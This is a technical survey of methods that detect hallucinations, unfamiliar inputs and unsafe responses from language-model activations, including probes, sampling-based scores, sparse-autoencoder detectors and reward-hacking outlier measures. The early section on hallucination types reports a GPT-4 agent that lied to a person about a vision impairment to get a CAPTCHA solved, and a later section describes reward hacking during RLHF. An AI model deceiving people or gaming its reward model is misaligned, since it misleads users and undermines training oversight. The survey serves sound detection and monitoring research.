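Researchers tried to detect false statements from the activations of ordinary language models before they tried to detect wrong verdicts from the activations of LLM judges. Published results on hallucination detection range from near-perfect to no better than guessing, sometimes for the same method. The results depend heavily on how a study defines hallucination and on who wrote the answers it tests.

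### Three meanings of "hallucination"

Suppose a model summarises a passage about the Sydney Harbour Bridge that gives no opening date. If the summary says the bridge opened in 1942, the claim is false, because it opened in 1932. If the summary says 1932, the claim is true but unsupported by the passage. If the model writes 1942 while its activations encode the correct year, it makes a claim that it represents as false.

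*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict reality, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied context. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) separates falsehoods that a model produces because it lacks the facts from those that it apparently represents as false. One example of the second kind is a GPT-4 agent that persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. In its written reasoning, the agent described this claim as an excuse.

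Writers disagree on whether such cases are hallucinations at all. *Usable XAI* (2024) treats statements that contradict what a model has learned as a problem of honesty, and keeps "hallucination" for fabrications. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, do nearly the opposite. Their target is an unsupported claim $a$ for which

$$P(a \text{ is supported} \mid Z) \le \beta, \qquad \beta < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

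where $Z$ is everything the model computes while processing the text and the probability comes from an ideal, perfectly calibrated probe. Nobody can build that probe. The definition serves to leave out errors that the model lacks the information to recognise.

Benchmarks usually label an answer by comparing it with a reference answer or a source. Errors that contradict information in the model therefore get the same label as errors made because the model lacks the information, and a detector's AUROC combines its performance on both.

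### Probes trained on true and false statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier called SAPLMA to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed short statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B and recorded the activations at five layers between the middle and the top. They trained the classifier, a small neural network, on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy was between 60% and 80%, according to *Usable XAI*.

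Recent probes of the same kind do far better on benchmarks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. It used up to 400 items from each of four datasets, with true and false answers or claims. The model read each one, and a probe classified the activation at its last token.

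On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the relevant facts, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 for every model. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common human misconceptions, they reached 0.904 to 0.925. A small neural network beat a linear probe by at most 0.01. These figures are for each model's best layer, and the test sets had only about 80 items, so the scores may be partly due to luck in choosing the layer. Aiersilan estimates that fixing one layer in advance would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02.

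### One shift of the mean

If a linear probe does as well as a neural network, the difference between true and false answers may have a simple form. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that it is mostly a difference between two averages. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets of supplied answers, with 4,135 to 20,000 examples each. Let $\mu_0$ be the average activation for true answers and $\mu_1$ the average for false ones. The mean shift is

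$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

For example, suppose two true answers have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), and two false ones have (3, 1) and (5, 3). The averages are (2, 2) and (4, 2), so the shift $\delta$ is (2, 0). A detector that uses only this shift scores each answer by its first coordinate and flags scores above 3, halfway between the averages. The true answers score 1 and 3, and the false ones 3 and 5. Of the four pairs of a false and a true answer, the detector scores the false answer higher in three and ties in one, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

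Removing the first coordinate leaves only the second, which has the values 1 and 3 in both groups, so the AUROC is 0.5. The second coordinate still helps when combined with the first, because the two rise and fall together within each group. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for both true answers and 2 for both false ones, which separates the groups perfectly.

The real activations behaved similarly. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

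| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression on all coordinates | 0.928 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

The penalty stops the probe from relying on noise in about 4,000 coordinates. Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 comes from the effect in the example, where other coordinates help cancel variation unrelated to truth. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for how the coordinates vary together, closed 73% of the gap by itself.

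Removing $\delta$ would have reduced logistic regression to chance on any data, because it makes the two groups' averages identical, and the best logistic regression then gives every coordinate a weight of zero. The drop to 0.499 is therefore weak evidence that the signal is simple. Better evidence is that, with $\delta$ left in, a neural network came within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in every combination. None of twelve more elaborate designs improved on the regression either.

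The "one shift" also differs between datasets. These shifts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12, so Lee and colleagues did not find a general direction for falsehood. They suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. When they pushed Qwen2.5-7B's activations along the TruthfulQA shift, the model answered that dataset's multiple-choice questions less truthfully. Removing the shift made it more truthful, so the direction affects the model's answers.

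### Why supplied answers are easier

Both studies give the model true and false answers to read. In deployment, the model writes the answer itself, and its mistakes are answers to which it gave a fairly high probability. A wrong answer from a benchmark may be one that the model would never produce, because it has plenty of information against it. Such an answer is easier to recognise than a plausible mistake that the model made itself.

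Pairing every question with both a true and a false answer also helps in other ways. The subject matter is the same on both sides, which leaves a cleaner signal for the probe to learn, and the two answers may differ in style. Aiersilan found that the spread of attention in the first layer separates true from false answers on HaluEval-QA with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. He suggests that attention narrows when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has barely begun to process the text, so a simpler difference, such as length, could also be responsible. On the three datasets that Lee and colleagues used, though, length alone was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of at most 0.61.

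Lee and colleagues also tested their detector on a model's own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a probe reached 0.943 on supplied answers. When they used the mean shift from those answers to classify 817 answers the model had written, the AUROC was 0.477. The mean shift for the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the one for supplied answers.

A probe can detect a model's own errors from its activations, but it has to be trained on the model's own answers. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained linear probes this way on three sizes of Qwen3. The AUROC was about 0.76 on trivia questions, 0.70 to 0.82 on school mathematics and 0.51 to 0.74 on medical questions. When they trained on two of these datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B instead, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57.

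One method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and learns them together with the probe. The model's weights stay fixed, but the vectors change how it processes the text, which makes errors easier to detect from its activations. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC for a 32-billion-parameter model from 0.755 to 0.868.

The method can also predict errors before the model starts its answer. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it did so better from the question alone than the plain probe did from the finished answer. A detector that uses only the question estimates whether the model can answer it, not whether a particular answer is true. In deployment, a detector can therefore do well partly by recognising hard questions. This doesn't help on paired data, where the true and false answers share a question, so the detector has to use the answer itself.

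Zhou, Medina and Chawla obtained similar results on the answers of three other models, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.83 for their probes. They favour a probe that averages the activations of several tokens, chosen by how uncertain the model was at each. Its AUROC, averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, is 0.768, the same as that of a probe that reads only the last token. On trivia, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no probe, had an AUROC within 0.04 of the best probe's for every model.

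### Spread across several answers

Some detectors need no labelled examples. They have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, on the assumption that a model without the relevant knowledge will give varying answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure the variation in the activations. They sample $K = 10$ answers and take the activation at the last token of each, from a middle layer. From each vector they subtract the average of its own coordinates, and they collect the inner products between the resulting vectors in a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$. The EigenScore is

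$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps the determinant above zero and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$.

For example, two answers might have vectors of length 1. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is $(0.69 - 6.91)/2 \approx -3.1$. If they are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. A higher score means more disagreement between the answers, and therefore a higher risk of hallucination.

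EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 on four question-answering datasets and three older models, under one of the two measures of correctness. It beat a comparison of the answers' wording in nearly every test. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the token probabilities of a single answer did slightly better than EigenScore. Chen and colleagues also tried energy, a score from out-of-distribution detection. Its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 and was no better than chance on most of the tests with longer answers.

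Aiersilan found that EigenScore performed at chance, with AUROCs of 0.433 to 0.529. EigenScore samples new answers to the question and never uses the supplied one, so a true and a false answer to the same question get the same score, apart from sampling noise. The result is therefore a consequence of the test and is almost no evidence about how well the method works. Aiersilan draws the same conclusion and expects such methods to do better on a model's own answers.

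**Semantic entropy** measures disagreement in meaning instead of wording or activations. A second model sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, and the score is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability in group $c$. If ten equally likely answers name Paris in ten different phrasings, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon, it is about 0.50, and with five meanings of two answers each it is 1.61. The main drawback is the cost of sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average.

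*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a detector that needs no sampling when it is used. For training, the researchers sample several answers to each question, compute their semantic entropy and label the question as high or low entropy. They then fit a logistic regression to predict that label from the model's activations in a single run. Training requires no reference answers, and the probe can use activations from before the model starts answering.

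All these methods can miss an error that the model repeats consistently. Chen and colleagues try to reduce the problem by cutting off extreme activation values, which raised EigenScore's AUROC by about 0.01. Zhou, Medina and Chawla induced such errors by having GPT-4.1-mini write misleading passages for questions that the models usually answered correctly. The passages often made most of 15 sampled answers wrong, and the models' token-level uncertainty on these questions tended to fall. If the sampled answers all repeat the passage's false claim, measuring their disagreement will not expose it.

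### The same detectors on the same answers

Published figures are hard to compare because studies use different models, prompts and sampling settings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets of models' own answers. It fits the trained detectors separately for each dataset and tests them on new items from the same dataset. The table shows the average AUROC on the question-answering datasets.

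| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.594 | 0.598 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

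The SAPLMA probe is the best of these for all four models, though it ties with asking the model for the largest one. Its AUROCs are well below those on supplied answers. Using activations doesn't always help. For Llama 3.2 3B, the detectors that use activations averaged 0.659 over all tasks, while those that use only probabilities averaged 0.665.

EigenScore's figures are much lower in the newer test than in the original study. The newer test used five samples instead of ten and a higher sampling temperature, and by default it averaged activations over all tokens of the answer. Chen and colleagues had found that performance improves with more samples, up to about 15, and that the last token's activations work better than an average. These settings may therefore explain part of the drop, along with the different models and labels.

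The semantic entropy probe often outperformed the semantic entropy estimates it was trained to predict. An estimate from five samples is noisy for any one question, but a probe fitted to many questions can average out some of that noise.

Results also depend on what counts as a hallucination. The SAPLMA probe reached 0.86 to 0.93 on tool use, where a hallucination is an incorrect call to a software tool. On news summaries, where the problem is more often an unsupported claim, it reached 0.57 to 0.67, and none of the 16 detectors exceeded 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an LLM judge, supplied all the labels in *OpenHalDet*, so even a perfect detector would appear to be wrong on any summary that GPT-4o-mini mislabeled.

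### Hidden states and attention together

Most probes read a single activation vector, although an error can occur anywhere in a long solution. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a detector that uses information from the whole process of answering. One branch takes the last layer's activations at every token of the question and answer and compresses them to 192 positions. A small network then summarises these in a single vector.

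The other branch takes attention maps as input. Each attention head has a map, a grid of how much each token draws on each other token. Gnosis shrinks every map to 256 by 256 cells and describes it with a small image-processing network and with fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention is spread and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. It combines these descriptions across heads and layers into a second vector. A final network uses the two vectors to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters.

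The researchers trained one detector per model on the model's own answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, and labelled each answer by comparing it with the known one. Each detector is therefore trained to detect wrong final answers, whatever the cause. The researchers excluded responses without a valid final answer, which made up 36% of one model's responses in the mathematics test.

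For the four models in the main comparison, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics and 0.83 to 0.89 on new trivia questions. On MMLU-Pro, an academic test absent from the training data, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.82. Gnosis usually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the same answers, but on mathematics answers by gpt-oss-20B, Gemini reached 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

For the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, the researchers measured what each branch contributes and compared Gnosis with a probe on the final answer token.

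| Detector | Mathematics | Trivia | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token probe | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis, attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis, both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Attention added nothing on trivia, where answers are short, and 0.03 on mathematics. Using all the tokens helped more. Lee and colleagues found that elaborate detectors don't beat logistic regression, but they tested supplied answers and limit their claim to that setting, so the results don't necessarily conflict. An elaborate detector has more to find in a solution thousands of tokens long. Gnosis came close to its full accuracy on mathematics and trivia after 40% of the response, early enough to stop a failing attempt.

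### The shape of a single text

A detector can also look for signs of hallucination in the geometry of the activations from a single forward pass over one text, without training a probe or sampling more answers. LLM-Check (2024) applies the idea behind EigenScore to the tokens of a single response. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), it computes the covariance matrix of the token activations and takes its average log-determinant.

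Raimondi and colleagues replace this average with a count. They place the activations of a text's tokens side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of directions whose strength is within a factor $\tau$ of the strongest:

$$D_\tau = \#\left\{ i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau \right\}.$$

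With $\tau = 4$, a text with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has a D-Score of 2, because only the first two ratios (1 and 2) are small enough. A text with values 10, 8, 4 and 3 has a D-Score of 4. The detector flags texts whose score exceeds a threshold. The researchers reason that when a claim conflicts with the model's information, the conflict adds its own directions to those for the claim. They prove that such directions raise the score if they are strong enough and perpendicular to the rest, but whether real hallucinations produce them has to be tested empirically.

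Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters processed existing responses that humans had annotated. The D-Score's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA, which marks factual errors and subjective or unverifiable statements, and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries from RAGTruth, which marks claims that the source does not support. LLM-Check reached 0.57 to 0.58 on FAVA and 0.52 to 0.55 on the RAGTruth summaries. With a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of sound texts, the D-Score detects only 12–18% of texts with hallucinations. These results use the best layer for each model. A longer text can also have a higher score simply because its matrix has more columns.

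The D-Score should work best on claims that the model represents as false. To test this, Raimondi and colleagues asked each model whether the FAVA texts contained hallucinations and, of the hallucinated texts, kept only those the model had flagged. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. They conclude that many of the detector's mistakes occur because the model cannot recognise the false claim. But the AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna-7B, and did not rise for Llama-2-7B. The Llama-3 result is based on 118 texts, and a user could have found the hallucinations among them by asking the model.

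## How are unfamiliar inputs detected from activations?

Most of the probes described so far learn from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, but an out-of-distribution detector learns only from normal examples. It models the activations that normal inputs produce and flags any new input whose activations lie far from them. This approach, called one-class modelling, is useful when nobody can collect the failures in advance, for example because attackers keep inventing new ones.

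The detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, which is higher for less typical inputs, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. An operator can set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of held-out normal inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate. The operator can't estimate from normal data how many problem inputs the detector will catch, because that depends on where those inputs lie.

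Detecting unfamiliar inputs also requires deciding what counts as normal. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) points out that language models learn from such a broad sample of the web that the boundary of their training data is blurry. Researchers therefore choose a narrower reference set, such as safe responses, texts on one subject, or the answers a model gave before further training.

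### Three older scores

The older scores come from research on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The Gaussian score is the Mahalanobis distance of a new input's activations from the mean of the reference activations, calculated using the reference covariance matrix. It suits normal data that form a single, roughly elliptical cloud.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new point to its $k$-th closest reference point, and it makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. Suppose half the reference points lie at −5 on a single coordinate and half at 5. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 5, so a new point at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although no reference point is near it. Its nearest-neighbour score is 5, which correctly marks it as unusual.

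The energy score uses the classifier's output instead of a distance. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, give it as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{L_c(x)},$$

where $L_c(x)$ is the raw value, or logit, for class $c$. Training raises a class's logit for inputs that resemble its examples, so an input that resembles none of them tends to have low logits and high energy. The classifier's confidence misses some of this because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 4 give a confidence of 73%, and so do logits of 1 and 0. But the energy is −5.31 for logits of 5 and 4 and −1.31 for logits of 1 and 0, which suggests a less familiar input.

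### Many coordinates and few examples

Fitting a Gaussian to activations with 4,096 coordinates requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million separate entries. Even with enough reference points to invert the matrix, the resulting Mahalanobis distances can be badly wrong. By chance, the reference points will vary less along some directions than activations normally do. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so ordinary differences along those directions look extreme.

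For normally distributed data with $d$ coordinates and $n$ reference points, the squared distance of a new normal point should average $d$. With an estimated covariance matrix it averages about

$$d \cdot \frac{n}{n-d-1}.$$

With 100 coordinates and 200 reference points, this is 202, about twice the correct value, but with 10,000 it is 101. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix, which stops the smallest variances from dominating.

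Nearest-neighbour distances have a different weakness, because in high dimensions the nearest and farthest reference points can be almost equally far from an input. If the coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1, two random points in 4 dimensions are about 2.7 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. In 4,096 dimensions they are about 90.5 apart, with about the same standard deviation. The problem is less severe for real activations because their coordinates are far from independent.

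### Comparing an input with its neighbours

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) exploit that structure with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They train one SAE per language model, with 16,384 features, on activations from about 206,000 safe examples. In some of the models, a typical input activates around 100 of these features. Nearby inputs should mostly activate the same features, because they involve similar concepts. For instance, two algebra solutions would share features that a recipe doesn't activate.

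Let $\phi(x)$ be the set of features active for input $x$, and $N(x)$ the safe inputs near it. Local sparsity means that the number of features active anywhere in the neighbourhood,

$$\left|\bigcup_{x' \in N(x)} \phi(x')\right|,$$

is on average much smaller than 16,384. A detector that compares an input only with its neighbours then has far fewer coordinates to deal with.

To test this, the researchers grouped the safe inputs into clusters and counted how many axes explain 90% of the variance within each cluster, using the features most often active in that cluster. The median was 22 for Llama 3 8B and 20 for Qwen3 8B. For all safe inputs together, using all the SAE features, the counts were 72 and 43. These are higher than the cluster medians but still far below the 16,384 dimensions.

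The simpler of their two detectors groups the safe inputs into 50 to 200 clusters and records the average feature strengths, $\mu_c$, for each cluster $c$. It then selects a mask $M$, the 25 to 400 features that are active most often across all the safe data. For a new input, the detector finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the differences in feature strength within the mask:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \left| z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j} \right|,$$

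where $z_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$.

The mask helps by removing noise. Suppose an unsafe input is 6 units farther from its cluster's centre than a safe one on the common features, while the rare features add anywhere from 0 to 30 units to any input's distance. The 6-unit difference is easy to miss when all features are counted, but it stands out once the rare features are masked.

The other detector learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for most models, fine-tunes the SAE slightly on that cluster. Its score is the SAE's error in reconstructing the activation.

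### Detecting unsafe responses

The researchers tested both detectors on six models, using the activation at the last token of each model's response. The unsafe examples covered toxic language, requests for harmful content and eight kinds of adversarial attack. The table averages the results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of unsafe examples caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

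| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to cluster centre, one shared mask | 0.904 | 47% |
| Reconstruction error, one mask per cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Single Gaussian (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of several Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Detection without unsafe training examples works, but local sparsity adds little to it. An ordinary mixture of Gaussians on the raw activations does about as well as the new detectors. One likely reason is that about 165,000 training examples are plenty for estimating a covariance matrix over 4,096 coordinates. When Chen and colleagues estimated a separate covariance matrix for each cluster from far fewer examples, Mahalanobis distance did worse than simple distances on four of the five larger models.

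Removing the mask lowered the AUROC by 0.119 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.090 for Gemma 4 26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 for the other four models. All clusters share this mask, so only the clustering makes the simpler detector local. A version that gave each cluster its own most frequent features had an average AUROC of only 0.790.

Within a cluster, safe and unsafe examples mostly activated the same masked features, but at different strengths. The method may partly explain this, because the mask keeps features that are common in safe data and discards any that only unsafe examples activate.

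The detectors also depend on unsafe examples more than the training procedure suggests. The researchers chose settings such as the number of clusters and the size of the mask by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute. With 100 clusters on Qwen3 8B, a mask of 200 features gave an AUROC of 0.915, while a mask of 50 gave 0.378, worse than guessing. Someone with only safe data could not have known which mask size to use.

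A theorem in the same work bounds how often the simpler detector's decisions on safe inputs differ from those of an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data. With $K$ clusters of equal size, $n$ safe examples and at most $s$ masked features that vary within a cluster, the part of this error due to sampling shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{Ks/n}$. The number of examples needed to find the right mask grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, which does not otherwise affect the bound. The bound treats the SAE as fixed and adds a separate term for clustering errors. It covers only how well the detector learns what safe data look like. Chen and colleagues note that local sparsity alone cannot establish whether unsafe inputs look different.

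### Harmless but new

In those tests, the safe examples came from the same sources as the training data. The researchers then added two harmless datasets that were not in the training data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. The simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and was below 0.5 for three of the six models. At the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar safe inputs, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones. It flagged them because they were unfamiliar, which does not help to find unsafe responses.

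A small labelled sample corrected most of this. The sample contained 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new harmless ones and half of the familiar safe ones. For each cluster, the researchers replaced the score with

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c,$$

and chose $a_c$ and $b_c$ so that $g$ predicted whether an example was unsafe. When a cluster had few labelled examples, they kept its values close to those fitted on all clusters together. The values have to differ between clusters, because rescaling every score in the same way would not change the AUROC.

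Raw scores from different clusters are hard to compare. On Llama 3 8B, one threshold flagged 5% of safe inputs overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, it flagged none of those inputs in 71 clusters and more than half in 7. Unsafe and new harmless inputs also concentrated in different clusters. Depending on the model, 2 to 9 clusters held half of the unsafe inputs, and 1 to 3 other clusters held half of the new harmless ones.

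After calibration, the two detectors had AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.990 across the six models, and the simpler one flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless inputs. A linear probe in the same comparison had AUROCs of 0.953 to 0.981.

These figures are weaker evidence about detection without labels than the small percentage implies. One per cent of the unsafe examples is about 3,100, and the offsets $b_c$ let the detector learn which clusters are dangerous, much as a classifier would. The harmless examples in the sample also came from the same two datasets as those in the test, so a third harmless dataset could cause false alarms again. Still, a much smaller sample, with around ten examples of each new kind, raised the simpler detector's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

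### Following features from layer to layer

A company that deploys a model for one purpose may want to reject requests about anything else. Shaheen and Mendelson look for such requests by following SAE features through the layers of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. At each layer, they average the feature strengths over all tokens, discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest.

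They then count which features follow which in texts from the permitted domain. Let $C_l(i,j)$ be the number of texts in which feature $i$ is among the top ten at layer $l-1$ and feature $j$ at layer $l$, and let $N_l(i)$ be the sum of these counts over all $j$. The estimated probability of a transition from $i$ to $j$ is

$$p_l(j \mid i) = \frac{C_l(i,j) + \alpha}{N_l(i) + \alpha D},$$

where $D$ is the number of features and the constant $\alpha$ keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. The score for a new text is the average of $-\log p_l(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features in adjacent layers. In business news, for example, a feature for acquisitions might often lead to one for financial reporting. A text with many such transitions gets a low score, and one with transitions rarely seen in business news gets a high score.

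The table compares this method with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the text is under a copy of the model fine-tuned on the permitted domain than under the original model. All figures are AUROCs for the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Permitted texts | Texts to reject | SAE transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews and sentence pairs (average of four datasets) | 0.963 | 0.999 |
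| One topic in AG News | The other three topics (average of four topics) | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| SNIPS requests about music, books and films | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| ROSTD, 13 kinds of request | Other requests | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Other requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The transitions have a clear advantage only on AG News, where the texts share a style and differ in topic. On CLINC150, rejecting 95% of the unwanted requests would also reject 83% of the permitted ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow purposes. The larger model reached 0.836 on CLINC150 but did worse than the smaller one on AG News.

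Transitions carry more information than a list of features. An earlier version that only checked whether features had appeared in the permitted domain had an AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs of features in adjacent layers raised it to 0.916, and sequences across three layers gave 0.913. More elaborate models of the sequence did no better than simple transition counts.

Some of the mistakes are due more to the labels than to the detector. When the permitted topic was business, the science and technology articles that the detector scored as most ordinary were mostly about company earnings. One reported that the computer maker Gateway had a smaller quarterly loss. The dataset labels it as technology, but many people would call it business news.

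### Unfamiliar inputs to a reward model

Developers often use a reward model, a judge that outputs only a number, to train another model. During training, the other model's answers move away from those the reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores may become less reliable. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, suggested out-of-distribution detection as a fallback, so that unfamiliar cases could go to a human operator.

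LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on a small reward model that compares summaries. They replaced the class logits with the rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the two summaries:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right).$$

The unfamiliar inputs were made by translating the English source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The energy score detected them with an AUROC of 0.63 when only the source text was translated, 0.73 when only the summary was, and 0.77 when both were. Even when both were translated, catching 95% of the translated pairs meant flagging 60% of the English ones.

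The energy score is less well justified for a reward model than for a classifier. Reward models learn from the difference between two rewards, so adding the same number to both rewards for a prompt would change the energy but not the training loss. Rewards also rise with quality, so two poor summaries of a familiar kind could have high energy and look unfamiliar.

### Outliers and reward hacking

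Reward hacking occurs when a model in training finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not prefer, such as padded or needlessly cautious ones. *InfoRM* (2024) connected this to outliers in the reward model's own activations. It describes a reward model, also called InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a vector $S$ before scoring it. Training favours vectors that predict which answer people prefer, $Y$, and discourages them from keeping anything else about the input, $X$:

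$$\max \; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

Here $I$ measures how much information two quantities share, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to compress. Outliers appeared among these vectors as the trained model began to exploit the reward model. The original work measured these outliers with an index of how far the clusters of answers had separated.

The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses Mahalanobis distance. The reference set is answers that the model gave before reinforcement learning, the stage at which it trains against the reward model. If their vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with $d$ coordinates, the squared distance $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of reference answers would be at least that far away. With two coordinates,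 for example, it flags answers with a $D^2$ above 9.21, or a distance above about 3.03. The paper uses the share of flagged answers, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, to measure how severe the hacking is.

The study trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and examined their answers on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was overly cautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. The hacked answers lay much farther from the reference set than the other answers written after training, most of which stayed close to it. The share of outliers was low early in training and later rose sharply. Neither straight-line distance nor cosine distance clearly separated the hacked answers in the example tested.

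The main text plots this separation but gives no AUROC, so the result is hard to compare with those of the other detectors. The actual false-alarm rate may also be higher than the nominal 1%, because the researchers kept only samples within a high-probability region to make the data more Gaussian. If this removed unusual reference answers, the remaining ones vary too little, which makes ordinary answers look more extreme than they are.

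The result also depends on the compression. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Miao and colleagues conclude that the measure applies only to InfoRM's vectors, so there is little reason to expect it to work unchanged on the activations of a general-purpose LLM judge.

They also used the distance during training, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward:

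$$r(x) - \gamma\, D(x).$$

GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers with those from InfoRM without the penalty. On prompts that test harmlessness, where hacking had been more common, the version with the penalty won 35–44% of comparisons and lost 16–20%, depending on the model. On prompts that test helpfulness, it won 26–32% and lost 19–28%.

The usual alternative is a penalty on changes in the model's token probabilities. The distance penalty won 51–62% of comparisons against this alternative on helpfulness prompts and lost 13–17%. On harmlessness prompts, it won only 30–33% and lost 24–28%. Its advantage was largest on the helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM already showed no obvious hacking. This fits the researchers' explanation that the distance penalty leaves the model freer to improve.

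GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and these verdicts, so any bias it has could affect both. Training with the penalty also directly reduces the share of outliers, so a low share is weaker evidence that hacking has stopped.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong verdicts

Xu and colleagues use the same kind of score in their work on surface cues, measuring distance from a reference set of the judge's activations for unaltered answers. Distance shows only that a cue has moved the activations, so they also require a drop in the judge's score.

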